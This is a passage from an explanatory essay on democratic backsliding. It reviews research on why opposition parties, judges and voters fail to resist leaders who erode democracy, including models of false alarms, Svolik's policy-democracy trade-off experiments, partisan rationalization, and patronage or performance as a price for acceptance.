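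Observers also have to remember the earlier steps, because someone who starts from 10 percent at each one never gets past 12 percent. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy 2026) describes Turkish voters who did something like this in the 2010 referendum on new rights and changes to the courts. These "cautioners" weighed each amendment separately, decided that the good ones outweighed the bad, and voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". "Alarmists" connected the amendments with the government's partisan appointments and polarizing rhetoric, and some wanted a general strike or a boycott of the vote. People who agreed that democracy was in danger still voted on opposite sides, because a third group, the "strategic alarmists", thought that a defeat would make the government more authoritarian and so voted yes.

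Somer and McCoy also describe opponents becoming more united as evidence accumulated. In March 2025, Democrats in the US Congress disagreed over whether to force a government shutdown in response to President Trump's dismissal of federal workers and refusal to spend money Congress had appropriated. Their Senate leader chose to avoid a shutdown, which angered many in the party. By late January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, the party had united around threatening a partial shutdown. The killings were shocking, and people could judge them without studying budget law, but ten months of other disputes had also passed, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

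Alarmists warn about many leaders who later leave office normally, and researchers have less reason to study those cases. Turkey alone therefore does not show that alarmists are right and those who urge caution are naive.

### Warnings from people who stand to gain

Most voters cannot follow constitutional law closely, so they rely on others to warn them. The leader's political opponents are the obvious people to do this, but they also want his job. The political scientist Michael Miller modelled this problem in *A Republic, If You Can Keep It* (2021). In Grillo and colleagues' simplified account, voters cannot see whether the leader is subverting democracy, while the opposition receives an imperfect signal and can call on people to mobilise. If the mobilisation succeeds, the opposition takes office, so it has a reason to raise false alarms.

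An opposition that often raises false alarms is much easier to ignore. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the government is subverting democracy, and that the opposition raises the alarm 90 percent of the time when it is. If the opposition also raises the alarm 10 percent of the time when the government is not subverting democracy, a voter who hears an alarm should put the chance of subversion at 50 percent. If it raises false alarms half of the time, the voter should put that chance at only 17 percent.

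Miller finds that democracy is most stable when both sides have a fair chance of winning elections. A leader who is almost certain to lose may subvert democracy because he has no other way to stay in office. If he is almost certain to win, his opponents' best route to power is mass protest, so they accuse him of subverting democracy too often. If he expects to be accused whatever he does, he has less reason to follow the rules. This is a problem for countries like Hungary, where one party dominated for years, because an opposition that cannot win elections most needs people to believe its warnings but also has the strongest motive to exaggerate them.

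In the model, voters who mobilise more readily to defend democracy can make it less stable, because if they answer every call, the opposition is tempted to call them out more often.

Journalists can face the same disbelief. *Propaganda, Alternative Media, and Accountability in Fragile Democracies* (Li, Raiha and Shotts, 2019) considers a country where an aspiring autocrat secretly controls the mainstream media. Independent outlets may expose him, but some of them accuse every leader. The paper mentions Peru's Canal N, which helped to bring down President Fujimori, and the American broadcaster Alex Jones, who called President Obama a "would-be dictator". When voters think an independent outlet is very likely to be malicious, they ignore it, and favourable coverage helps the autocrat win re-election.

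Partly reliable outlets can also weaken a leader's incentive to find good policies. Suppose a competent leader can raise his chance of re-election from 50 to 90 percent by working hard to find the right policy. If there is a 50 percent chance that the outlet is malicious, and voters believe its accusations, hard work gains him only 20 percentage points instead of 40. He may decide it is not worth the trouble. Voters who heed every warning about autocrats may therefore get worse government from ordinary politicians.

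A leader may even gain support by alarming voters. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato in which a relatively moderate leader weakens a check on his power, lets voters fear the worst, and then chooses a milder policy than they expected. Their relief wins him support he would not otherwise have had.

### What opposition movements did

Past cases offer some evidence on whether opponents should respond cautiously or forcefully. In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk compare Venezuela, Turkey, Thailand, Bolivia and Ecuador, each of which elected an outsider who then tried to expand his power. They call an opposition's response moderate if it aims to block a particular measure or win the next election, and radical if it aims to remove the leader before his term ends, for example through a coup or by asking friendly judges to ban his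 party.

Opponents in all five countries mostly began with moderate responses. Turkey's secular establishment had good reason to distrust Erdoğan, who had said in 1996 that democracy was like a streetcar, which you get off when you reach your stop. In December 2003, four-star generals met secretly to discuss the danger that his party would dismantle the constitution, but could not agree on what to do. Twenty days later they invited him to a briefing and asked him what the streetcar remark meant. Hardliners failed to persuade the more cautious officers and did not know whether the public would support a coup.

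The countries diverged after their leaders won a second time. Opponents in Venezuela, Turkey and Thailand turned to radical methods, and democracy broke down in all three. The leaders of Venezuela and Turkey consolidated their power, while the army overthrew Thailand's leader. Ecuador's opposition stayed moderate, and Rafael Correa left office when his term ended in 2017, after narrowly deciding against seeking another. Bolivia's democracy also survived for years with a mostly moderate opposition, until a crisis over term limits and alleged election fraud forced Evo Morales out in 2019.

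Cleary and Öztürk adapted their framework from Laura Gamboa's *Opposition at the Margins* (2017), which argues that opposition strategy was critical to democracy's survival in Colombia and its collapse in Venezuela. President Álvaro Uribe's opponents in Colombia relied mainly on Congress and the courts, and he left office in 2010 after the Constitutional Court blocked him from running for a third term.

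Chávez's opponents in Venezuela took greater risks. Somer and McCoy relate that they were calm at first and did not even coordinate their candidates for his constitutional assembly. In 2002 and 2003 they tried to remove him through a military coup, mass protests and a general strike. These failed attempts gave him reasons to purge the army and the state oil company. The opposition then called the 2004 recall referendum fraudulent, which made it harder to persuade its supporters to vote in local elections later that year. In 2005 it boycotted the legislative elections at the last minute, and Chávez's party took complete control of the legislature.

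These cases suggest that a failed attempt to oust a leader harms opponents more than a failed attempt to block a bill. Cleary and Öztürk argue that a failed ouster lets the leader portray opponents as enemies of democracy and gives him a pretext for taking more power. A moderate response also keeps the opposition in the institutions it can use to resist next time. *Prof. Corrales*, an interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, makes a related case for contesting elections even when they are unfair, because autocratic leaders want their opponents to believe that resistance is futile.

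However, this evidence comes from only five countries plus Colombia, and the direction of causation is uncertain. Opponents usually turned to radical methods after crushing defeats, and a leader strong enough to inflict those defeats might have destroyed democracy anyway. The opposition is also rarely a single actor. In Turkey, military officers attempted the 2016 coup, and the main opposition parties condemned it but still lived under the state of emergency that followed. According to Somer and McCoy, Turkish opposition parties generally avoided boycotts and civil disobedience until recently. This may have slowed the country's decline, but it did not stop it.

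### Why judges hold back

Judges hesitate partly because a court normally decides whether a single measure is lawful and may have no way to consider the measures that came before it. Cleary and Öztürk report that courts in Venezuela, Bolivia and Ecuador ruled against the government on some important matters but ultimately let it replace the constitution. All three presidents had campaigned on replacing it, so a judge who blocked them would have been opposing an electoral mandate.

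A court or legislature may also let a leader expand his powers because it might want him to have them in a future emergency, such as an epidemic, according to a model by William Howell, Kenneth Shepsle and Stephane Wolton that Grillo and colleagues summarise. Refusing would keep him in check during normal times but leave him unable to respond in a crisis. He can therefore ask for as much as the other institution will tolerate, and later ask for more. Hungary's grant of decree powers to Orbán in March 2020 resembles this, except that his own party controlled parliament, so the decision involved little independent judgment.

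A court that acts too forcefully against a leader can help him justify replacing its judges, though he may already have replaced them if it waits too long. In 2008, six of the eleven judges on Turkey's Constitutional Court voted to close Erdoğan's party, one vote short of the required majority. When the government asked voters to approve changes to the court two years later, it could point to judges who had nearly banned the country's most popular party.

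### Leaders whose aims were no secret

Some leaders hid very little, so uncertainty about their intentions cannot explain every failure to resist. Chávez had led an attempted coup in 1992 and promised a new constitution in 1998. His opponents knew this and still split their votes among competing candidates for the assembly that would write it. Orbán said in a 2014 speech that he was building an "illiberal state", then won two-thirds majorities in 2018 and 2022. Salvadorans re-elected Bukele by a huge margin in 2024, three years after the judges' dismissal.

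One reply is that announcements are also ambiguous. Many Venezuelans could reasonably see the new constitution as a democratic reform because it let voters recall a president. That reply is less convincing for El Salvador, where people could watch the dismissals happen. If most citizens understood what Bukele was doing and wanted it, better warnings would not have helped.

The closet-autocrat model also assumes that the leader knows what he wants from the start. Cleary and Öztürk cite work by Gretchen Helmke suggesting that presidents may grab power because they feel weak and distrust their rivals, without intending to undermine democracy. Erdoğan's early reforms may have been partly sincere. If a leader's aims change in office, even a perfect observer could not tell from his first steps what he will do later.

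Leaders are also uncertain about how strongly their opponents will react, so Cleary and Öztürk expect them to start slowly. Moving slowly is then less a disguise than a way to find out what they can get away with, which gives early resistance a better chance. In 2002, Thai Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra proposed an "ethics oversight board" to monitor the media, then withdrew the plan after a harsh public reaction. His critics could defeat the proposal without agreeing on whether he was an autocrat.

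## Voters who put party and policy ahead of democratic principles

Opponents who cannot tell what a leader intends have a reason to hesitate, but many of his supporters may understand that he is weakening democracy and vote for him anyway. In *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019), Yale political scientist Milan Svolik argued that voters in a polarized electorate will trade democratic principles for partisan interests.

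Svolik thinks ordinary surveys badly overstate how much people care about democracy, because respondents don't have to give anything up to say they support it. More than 85 percent of Americans agree that democracy is better than any other form of government. In an interview for Democracy Paradox's *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), he says that people in most rich democracies rate the importance of living in one at eight, nine or ten out of ten. Voters do have to give something up when the candidate whose policies they like proposes something undemocratic and the candidate who respects the rules has policies they dislike. This choice is the policy–democracy trade-off.

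### How polarization protects a leader

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, write the trade-off as a formula. With a single policy issue, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate is

*U* = −*a*(*v* − *c*)² − *dM*.

Here *v* is the policy the voter wants, *c* is the policy the candidate offers, and *a* is how much she cares about the issue. *M* measures how undemocratic the candidate is, and *d* is how much she cares about democracy. All voters in this model dislike manipulation, but they differ in what they would have to give up to punish it.

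Suppose that policies run from 0 on the left to 10 on the right. The leader stands at 7 and the challenger at 3, with *a* = 1 and *d* = 8. If both respect the rules, everyone to the right of 5 votes for the leader. If the leader adopts an undemocratic position (*M* = 1), a voter at 5.5 switches, because the challenger's policies are only slightly worse for her. A voter at 8 stays, because the challenger is five units away and the leader only one. The dividing line moves to

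5 + *d* / (2*a* × the distance between the candidates) = 5 + 8/(2 × 4) = 6.

The leader therefore loses only the voters between 5 and 6. He would lose those between 5 and 7 if the candidates stood closer together, at 6 and 4, but only those between 5 and 5.5 if they stood at 9 and 1.

His losses also depend on how many voters are near the middle. Imagine two countries, each with 100 voters split evenly between the candidates on policy. In the moderate country, 20 voters are between 5 and 6, so the leader drops from 50 votes to 30. In the polarized country only 5 are, so he keeps 45. Suppose the manipulation also gains him 10 votes. He then loses the moderate country with 40 votes and wins the polarized one with 55, although voters in both care equally about democracy.

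Differences over several issues can add up in the same way. If people who are far to the right on taxes are also far to the right on immigration, they have two reasons to reject the other party's candidate. If they lean right on one issue and left on the other, the differences partly cancel out, and they give up less by switching to that candidate.

Voters can also make this trade without being polarized, according to a model by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski, summarised by Grillo and colleagues. In the model, voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad leader with a better one. When the leader is popular and his likely challengers are extreme, voters see little use in being able to replace him, so they keep him even as he tilts elections in his favour. This may describe El Salvador under Bukele better than Svolik's model does, because Bukele's support was so broad.

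### What Americans did in an experiment

Graham and Svolik tested their model on a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018. Each respondent made sixteen choices between two candidates for a state legislature. The profiles listed each candidate's age, gender, race, profession, experience and party, along with one economic policy, one social policy and one further action or statement, all varied at random.

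In some scenarios the last item was innocuous for both candidates, such as having served on the committee that set the legislature's schedule. In others, one candidate had done or said something undemocratic. For example, he might have supported a redistricting plan that gave his party ten extra seats despite a decline in the polls, proposed fewer polling stations in areas that favoured the other party, or said that the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The wording avoided terms like "gerrymandering" and "voter suppression", so respondents had to judge the act for themselves.

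An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's average vote share from 50 to 38.3 percent. Graham and Svolik consider this penalty small, but it would turn a tie into a 23-point defeat.

However, random profiles produce many unusual contests, such as those between two members of the same party or those in which the Republican is to the left of the Democrat. When Graham and Svolik kept only contests between the parties, the penalty fell to 10.4 points. It fell to 7.3 when the candidates also had different platforms, and to 3.5 when the Republican was also to the right of the Democrat on both policies. The last figure comes from the most realistic contests but is the least certain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.6 to 9.5, so the true penalty could be zero or almost three times the estimate.

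The penalty varied with policy and party much as the model predicts. Respondents who saw little difference between the candidates' policies penalized the undemocratic candidate by 12.9 percentage points, while those who strongly preferred one candidate's policies did so by only about 3. In contests between the parties, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate when both candidates respected democratic rules. That share fell to 54.8 percent when their own party's candidate broke the rules, a loss of about one in eight supporters.

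An undemocratic candidate lost about a third of the support he would otherwise have had from members of the opposing party. Graham and Svolik estimate that respondents were about half as severe towards undemocratic candidates from their own party, a bias that was about equal among Democrats and Republicans. Only independents who leaned towards a party deserted its undemocratic candidates in large enough numbers to defeat them. Most strong partisans preferred an undemocratic candidate from their own party to a democratic one from the other.

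In a party primary, voters can reject an undemocratic candidate without helping the other party. The penalty was somewhat larger in contests between two candidates of the same party, at 13.3 points. But the voters who punished a candidate most were supporters of the other party, and most states do not let them vote in that candidate's primary.

Voters also punished some violations more than others. Candidates who wanted to prosecute journalists lost 16.1 points, and those who wanted to ignore courts lost 14.1. Those who supported redistricting for two extra seats lost 10.6, and those who supported rule by executive order lost 10.5. Voters thus punished open defiance modestly more than the measures closest to lawful executive aggrandizement. They punished candidates even more for underpaying their taxes or having extramarital affairs.

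### An assault on the eve of an election

Real elections rarely show how voters respond to a candidate's undemocratic behaviour alone, because it usually becomes known alongside everything else about him. Graham and Svolik found an exception in Montana's 2017 special election for its only seat in the US House of Representatives. On the evening before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a reporter for *The Guardian* who had been questioning him about health care. The state's three main newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. But most Montanans vote by absentee ballot, and election officials had already received more than 90 percent of those ballots.

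Graham and Svolik compared absentee and election-day votes in 87 precincts, using the November 2016 House election as a baseline to account for lasting differences between the two kinds of voter. They estimate that Gianforte lost 3.6 points among election-day voters because of the assault. Their figures imply a loss of about 8 points in a precinct that had split evenly in 2016, and close to zero where Republicans had won three-quarters of the vote.

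Gianforte won by 50.2 to 44.1 percent, with the rest going to a Libertarian. About 73 percent of the ballots were absentee. If those voters had also seen the news and reacted the same way, his share of the two-party vote would have fallen from about 53.2 to 50.6 percent, which would still have been enough to win.

This evidence comes from actual votes, so it is a valuable check on the experiment. But hitting a reporter is a different kind of act from taking over a court, and Graham and Svolik acknowledge that voters may have seen it simply as a sign of bad character. The data are also at the precinct level, so they cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

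### Other countries and newer studies

Svolik first tried such an experiment in Venezuela, soon after Nicolás Maduro succeeded Chávez. He told Democracy Paradox that left-wing voters there put their economic interests ahead of democracy. Right-wing voters were harder to test, because the leaders undermining democracy at that time were on the left.

Svolik and his co-authors later ran experiments in seven European countries, from Sweden to Serbia. Supporters of centrist, green and moderately left-wing parties were much more willing to put democracy first than supporters of parties on the right, especially the far right. Far-right voters seemed to put less weight on democracy itself. The researchers had suspected that these voters might instead care more about their main issue, such as immigration, but left-wing voters were just as committed to their own policies. Svolik does not know whether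 far-right parties attract people who care less about democracy or cause their supporters to care less about it.

By 2026 he had run experiments in about twenty countries. He says it is very hard to find one where voters on average are indifferent to undemocratic behaviour or reward it. Even people who score high on measures of authoritarian personality usually punish it a little. So leaders seem to gain votes despite their violations.

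*Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026) used a format closer to everyday news. In the days before the 2024 presidential election, 3,008 Americans read a short article about a state law that would let the Secretary of State, a member of the state's government, appoint special election commissioners and order new elections. The article included criticism from the other party and from a non-partisan organisation. Support for the law was still 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when respondents' own party had passed it. In Poland, 2,000 people read about a plan to take control of public television, and the gap was 20 points. The Polish gap may be larger partly because respondents could choose their most and least liked parties from a long list, while Americans had only two options.

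Petrova (2026), in *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*, reports a similar pattern in another new American study. People's attitudes to breaking democratic norms often depended on which party stood to gain. Apparent differences in how much the two parties' supporters valued democracy also depended heavily on the issue, so the European difference between left and right may not hold everywhere.

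### Whether voters know what they are accepting

A voter who supports an undemocratic candidate may be knowingly trading democratic principles for party or policy. She may instead be rationalizing, persuading herself that what her side did was democratic. Or she may believe that democracy lets an elected majority do as it likes. All three voters would make the same choice on election day, but they would probably answer other questions differently.

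| Account | Calls the act undemocratic in general? | Calls it undemocratic when her own side does it? | Accepts it from an elected government she opposes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing trade | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rationalization | Yes | No | No |
| Different idea of democracy | No | No | Yes |

Graham and Svolik have evidence for the first account. One to three weeks before the experiment, they asked the same respondents to rate political practices, including those the candidates in the experiment would later propose. The vast majority correctly called those practices undemocratic. The main results hardly changed when they used each person's own rating of how undemocratic a practice was. In later work, Svolik described the practices as events in other countries, so that people would judge them without thinking of their own party. He concludes that most people know what they are giving up,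 though he considers the question open.

Svolik says almost everyone dislikes gerrymandering when asked about it directly. Yet Californians approved a partisan redistricting plan in a referendum to counter Republican redistricting in Texas. Many of them presumably knew the plan was unfair but thought the alternative was worse. Bor and Mazepus cite research by Alia Braley and colleagues suggesting that people who value democracy may support undemocratic measures because they fear the other party will subvert democracy first.

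But the advance ratings do not rule out rationalization. They show that people know a rule in the abstract, but those people may still find a reason why it does not apply to their own party. Krishnarajan (2022), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, therefore asked people to judge particular acts. He showed about 3,300 Americans descriptions of fictional politicians whose behaviour was either ordinary or undemocratic and served either left-wing or right-wing policies. The respondents rated how democratic the behaviour was and explained their answers in their own words.

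Right-wing respondents did not seem to recognise undemocratic behaviour when it served right-wing policies, but they condemned the same behaviour when it served left-wing ones. They even rated a right-wing violation as at least as democratic as ordinary left-wing behaviour that broke no rules. Left-wing respondents were just as biased in the other direction. The written answers suggest that some people ignored the violation and judged the policy instead, while others treated whatever was good for the country as good for democracy.

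Krishnarajan repeated the main part of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies and found the same pattern. The pattern was more common in countries that had recently experienced backsliding than in old, well-functioning democracies. This could mean that rationalization contributes to backsliding, or that living through backsliding gives people more to rationalize.

Ratings like these may also overstate how sincere people are. Suppose a politician hosts a dinner for a group that wants more immigration. This breaks no democratic rule, so a right-wing respondent who calls it undemocratic may only mean that it is bad. Svolik makes the related point that people are good at inventing flattering reasons for choices they have already made. A voter might know that her party broke the rules and still refuse to admit it to a researcher.

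Bor and Mazepus tested whether leaders can help their supporters rationalize an undemocratic measure. In some versions of their articles, the governing party defended the measure by saying either that its majority gave it a mandate or that the other party threatened democracy. In the United States, neither defence had a measurable effect. In Poland, where the researchers made inattentive people read the article again, the defences raised support by 6 to 8 points among the party's own followers and had no effect on anyone else. Leaders' excuses therefore seem to matter less than party loyalty. That fits the view that voters knowingly trade democratic principles for party or policy, but it also fits rationalization if people can come up with their own excuses.

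The third account has mixed support. Bor and Mazepus cite a finding by Guy Grossman and colleagues that many voters regard whatever an elected leader does as democratic. In other experiments, British and Spanish respondents endorsed weaker courts and a stronger executive when they heard that the majority wanted them. But German and Polish respondents in a study by Kaftan and Gessler objected more to attacks on liberal safeguards than to attacks on majority rule, the opposite of what this account would predict.

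In Svolik's European experiments, far-right voters were more tolerant than other voters of attacks on civil liberties, fair elections, and checks and balances. This is evidence against the explanation that they simply did not count civil liberties as part of democracy, because in that case they should have tolerated attacks on civil liberties but defended fair elections.

Voters forgive their own party much more than the other, which is further evidence that a different idea of democracy is not the main explanation. Someone who sincerely believes that a majority may override the courts should accept it when the other party wins too. A different idea of democracy could explain why people forgive both parties to some extent, but not the gap between them. That gap fits either voters knowingly trading democratic principles for party or policy, or voters rationalizing what their party does, and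 experiments have not yet shown how many do each.

### What hypothetical candidates can and cannot show

Respondents in these experiments know that their choices will not put anyone in office. They may choose the candidate who respects democratic principles because that seems the respectable answer, in which case voters in real elections would penalize violations less than the experiments suggest. Respondents also see each violation described in a plain sentence, next to only a few other facts. In real politics, the same measure might be one clause in a long bill, and the two parties would disagree about what it does.

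Only 56 percent of Bor and Mazepus's American respondents could say which party had passed the law in the article they had just read. Some people may therefore fail to punish a violation because they have not taken in who did what, rather than because they are trading away democratic principles or rationalizing. Among respondents who remembered the details, however, the advantage for their own party was 27 points instead of 10. Bor and Mazepus warn that comparing people by what they remembered can bias the result. But it would make sense for attention to increase partisanship, since people can only favour their own party if they know which party acted.

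Other features of the experiments may make voters look more forgiving than they are. Respondents read an accusation once, while a real campaign can repeat it for months. Graham and Svolik asked people to choose one of two candidates, but in a real election a disappointed supporter can stay home. In related work, they found that the more strongly respondents preferred an undemocratic candidate, the more likely they were to abstain. Each profile contained at most one violation, so the results provide little evidence about how voters would treat a leader with a long record of them.

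A small penalty can still decide a close election, because the margin moves by about 7 points if 3.5 percent of voters switch sides. Graham and Svolik calculate that only 5.1 percent of House districts had smaller margins than that in 2016, and 15.2 percent did in 2018. In the other districts, a candidate from the majority party could probably have broken a democratic rule and still won. Voters with the same attitudes can therefore protect democracy in a close national race but have almost no effect in a region that one party dominates.

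Polarization is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Druckman, in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, accepts that hostility between the parties has probably made democracy work less well, but argues for considering more causes among both politicians and citizens. The experiments measure how voters respond once a politician has proposed a violation, so they cannot show why he proposed it or why his party went along.

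### What better warnings could change

These findings support premise 2, because voters could remove a leader who weakens democracy and many choose not to. Judges and opposition parties hesitate because they are uncertain, but these voters accept weaker democracy to get the party or policies they prefer. A warning that a court is getting weaker therefore gives no useful information to a voter who has already decided that lower taxes are worth a weaker court.

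Warnings may not do much to persuade rationalizing voters either, especially warnings from the other party. Every respondent in Bor and Mazepus's experiments read criticism of the measure, and party loyalty still shaped their answers. The criticism may still have done some good, since other research they cite finds that criticism can lower people's opinion of politicians who violate democratic norms. Warnings should work best on voters who have not noticed a violation and have no strong preference between the parties. There may be enough of these voters to decide a close election, but not to remove a leader who is far ahead.

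If voters knowingly trade democratic principles for the policies they want, that also casts doubt on premise 3, that gradualness is one cause of the failure to resist. A leader gains little by spreading the programme over ten years if voters would accept all of it at once. Gradualness would matter mainly for voters who might have objected to the whole programme but find each step too small to change their vote.

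Svolik's model suggests a different remedy, which is to reduce how much voters give up on policy when they switch sides. Orbán's main competitor in the 2026 election, Péter Magyar, was a conservative who had left Fidesz. Before the vote, Svolik observed that Magyar was not really more liberal than Orbán but promised to be less corrupt and more democratic. A right-wing Hungarian could therefore vote against Orbán without giving up many of the policies she wanted. Such challengers should emerge more easily in countries with many parties, but Israel has many parties and Benjamin Netanyahu has still stayed in power for most of a long period. Asked about this case, Svolik replied that leaders like Netanyahu, Orbán and Trump are unusually good at winning elections, so a challenger with similar policies may still struggle to match their appeal.

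## Growth, benefits and public jobs as a price for acceptance

Party loyalty can outweigh a voter's dislike of undemocratic behaviour, and better living conditions may do the same. Many leaders who weakened democracy also raised incomes, made the streets safer or paid families money that earlier governments had not. Some of their supporters may have accepted weaker checks on their leaders' power in return.

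Leaders can win acceptance through general performance, broad benefits or patronage. General performance, such as growth or safety, helps almost everyone. Broad benefits, such as a child allowance, go to everyone who meets a legal condition. Patronage, such as a job that a mayor controls, goes to particular people, and the leader's allies can take it away from anyone disloyal. A mother who receives a child allowance can vote against the government without being singled out to lose the payment, while someone who depends on patronage may feel she has to support a leader she wants gone.

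### What leaders gave their supporters

Turkey's economy grew by about 7 percent a year in Erdoğan's first five years in office, and his government extended health care and social assistance to many poor families. In El Salvador, the official homicide rate fell from more than 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about 2 in 2024. Carothers and Hartnett (2024) point out in *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* that homicides had already fallen significantly in the three years before Bukele's election in 2019, so he cannot take credit for the whole decline. But the rest came during his presidency, much of it under a state of emergency in which police arrested tens of thousands of people. His approval rating has at times exceeded 90 percent.

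Poland's Law and Justice party relied more on a broad benefit. In 2016 it began paying families 500 złoty a month (then about €115) for every child after the first, and in 2019 it extended the payment to all children. The party's vote share rose from 38 percent in 2015 to 44 percent in 2019, despite its conflict with the courts.

From 2003, Chávez's government in Venezuela offered free clinics, literacy classes and subsidised food through its "missions", which the state oil company largely paid for. Oil cost around $10 a barrel when he won his first election and more than $100 at its peak in 2008. The official poverty rate roughly halved in the five years after the missions began, though such a rise in the oil price would have helped any government.

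Venezuela also used public money to punish opponents. In 2004, officials circulated a list of several million people who had signed a petition to recall Chávez. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and his co-authors later matched the names to household surveys. After the list came out, the signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

A public works programme in Hungary employed about 200,000 people at its peak in the mid-2010s. It paid less than the minimum wage but more than unemployment assistance, and many poor villages had little other work. Mayors had a large say in who got a place. The political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young studied elections in rural Hungary and found that some mayors threatened to exclude people who did not vote as the mayor wanted.

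Such a threat can work even when the ballot is secret. Suppose losing her place would cost a villager 600,000 forints a year, and she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the mayor will find out how she voted. Voting against him then costs her 60,000 forints on average, while her vote will almost never decide the election. If everyone in her position voted against the governing party, it might lose power and the threat might disappear. But none of them can count on the others to do so, which is the same problem Weingast's two groups of citizens face.

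Patronage can also secure the support of business. Carothers and Hartnett describe how Daniel Ortega, in his first decade back in power in Nicaragua, kept the poor on his side through patronage and business leaders through lucrative contracts. In Hungary, European Union funds, worth several percent of national income in some years, helped the whole economy grow and gave the government contracts to award to friendly firms.

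### Whether competence excuses a violation

We can't tell from these cases whether voters forgave violations because of good results or would have supported the leader anyway. Frederiksen (2022), in *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?*, tested this in Britain, the Czech Republic, Mexico, South Korea and the United States. As in Graham and Svolik's experiment, respondents judged fictional candidates whose features varied at random. Frederiksen expected respondents to penalise undemocratic behaviour less when the candidate was competent.

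Candidates gained support for competence and lost it for undemocratic behaviour, but neither effect changed the size of the other. Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser reproduced the main results from scratch in different software, and the results also held under other statistical models.

An undemocratic candidate can still gain a lot from being competent. Suppose competence adds 10 percentage points to a candidate's support and violating democratic rules removes 10. If an incompetent candidate who respects the rules gets 45 percent, a competent one gets 55. If both violate the rules, they get 35 and 45 percent. The competent violator loses as much support as the incompetent one, but is still as popular as an incompetent candidate who broke no rules.

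If real voters behave this way, they still count a violation of democratic norms against a leader who delivers good results, and it should hurt him more once those results no longer make up for it. However, a leader who controls the main television channels can influence how competent he appears, which the experiment's candidates cannot do.

### Why poor voters might give up checks

Frederiksen's respondents treated competence and democratic behaviour as two separate goods. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) argue in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* that voters may sometimes see the checks themselves as the problem. They were trying to explain referendums in Latin America in which voters approved constitutions that strengthened the president. These constitutions won 72 percent of the vote in Venezuela in 1999, 64 percent in Ecuador in 2008 and 61 percent in Bolivia in 2009.

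In their model, a poor majority elects a president who cares about the poor but also wants money for himself. The state can raise at most *T* in taxes, and an unchecked president would keep *R* of that, leaving *T* − *R* for the poor. The rich cannot profitably bribe him, because he already has what he wants.

With checks, the legislature stops the president from keeping anything, which makes him cheap to bribe. The rich are well enough organised to do so with probability *q*. If he cares mainly about his own income, he then gives the poor nothing, so they can expect (1 − *q*)*T* on average. They are better off without checks if

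*T* − *R* > (1 − *q*)*T*, which simplifies to *q* > *R*/*T*.

Suppose the state can raise 100 and an unchecked president would keep 20. The poor should then vote to remove the checks if they think there is more than a 20 percent chance that the rich will bribe him. If oil doubles revenue to 200, the threshold falls to 10 percent, because in the model the amount the president keeps does not grow with revenue. This may partly explain why removing checks appealed to voters in Venezuela.

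Honest courts make the poor more willing to keep checks. If the chance of an attempted bribe is 30 percent but honest judges would prevent half of such deals, the chance of a successful bribe is 15 percent. That is below the 20 percent threshold in the first example, so the poor keep the checks. A leader who captures the courts early therefore gives poor voters less reason to defend the legislature later.

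There is some evidence for this account. Acemoglu and colleagues found that supporters of the new constitutions in all three countries complained about an "oligarchy" that controlled politics through the legislature, although the presidents' speeches did not explicitly argue that checks make a president cheaper to buy. Using a 2008 survey of 18 Latin American countries, they also found that poorer people and those who favoured redistribution were more likely to support a president closing congress if they lived where democracy was weaker or more captured by the elite.

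More recent models have mostly moved away from class conflict. Grillo and colleagues suggest this may be because support for democracy varies so much within classes. The basic model also covers only one round of decisions. It assumes that the unchecked president pays the poor because he cares about them, and they cannot make him continue if he stops caring.

### Paying for security with liberty

Gratton and Lee (2022), in *Liberty, Security, and Accountability*, consider voters who do think about later periods. In each period, a voter chooses between a liberal government, which respects the constitution, and an illiberal one, which offers more security but less liberty. She wants the illiberal government only during crises. But once in office, that government controls what she learns about whether the crisis is over, and she knows this when she elects it.

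A simplified example shows why this can keep the government in power even though she knows about the censorship. Suppose that 30 percent of periods are crises, and that she wants an illiberal government whenever the chance of a crisis is at least 50 percent. If she had full information, she would keep it 30 percent of the time. The government can instead let alarming news through in every crisis and in three out of seven calm periods. Alarming news then appears in

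0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

of all periods, and half of those are crises. When she hears it, the chance of a crisis is exactly 50 percent, so she keeps the government. Censorship has doubled its time in office without fooling her about the odds. If half of all periods were crises, the government could hide everything and stay forever.

Similarly, El Salvador's legislature declared a state of emergency in March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in a weekend, and kept renewing it every month even when homicides had become rare. Voters can't easily tell whether the killings would return without it. The government may be right that they would, but it also has a strong incentive to say so.

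Gratton and Lee also find that strong checks can backfire. If the constitution makes liberal governments ineffective in a crisis, voters are more likely to turn to an illiberal one. And if other safeguards make a complete takeover less likely, voters may be more willing to risk electing an illiberal government. Stronger safeguards would then slow the move toward autocracy but could make it more likely to begin. As evidence that fear matters, they show that people in established democracies who worry more about physical and economic threats tend to consider civil rights less important. This correlation does not show that the worry came first.

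### Whether poor results bring such leaders to power

Carothers and Hartnett tested whether backsliding begins where democratic governments have delivered little, as one might expect if voters trade checks on power for results. They looked at twelve countries in the five years before the election that brought the backsliding leader to power. Inequality was falling in eight of them and roughly stable in the other four. Poverty fell in nine. Growth was steady in most countries, and relatively high in Poland, Turkey, India, Bangladesh and the Philippines. Only Brazil, Hungary and Tunisia had suffered a major downturn.

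Most of the winners had not asked voters to give up democracy either. Only Duterte in the Philippines, Trump in the United States and Bolsonaro in Brazil had specifically promised systemic antidemocratic actions. Carothers and Hartnett conclude that backsliding has less to do with democracies failing to deliver for their citizens than with their failure to constrain ambitious leaders.

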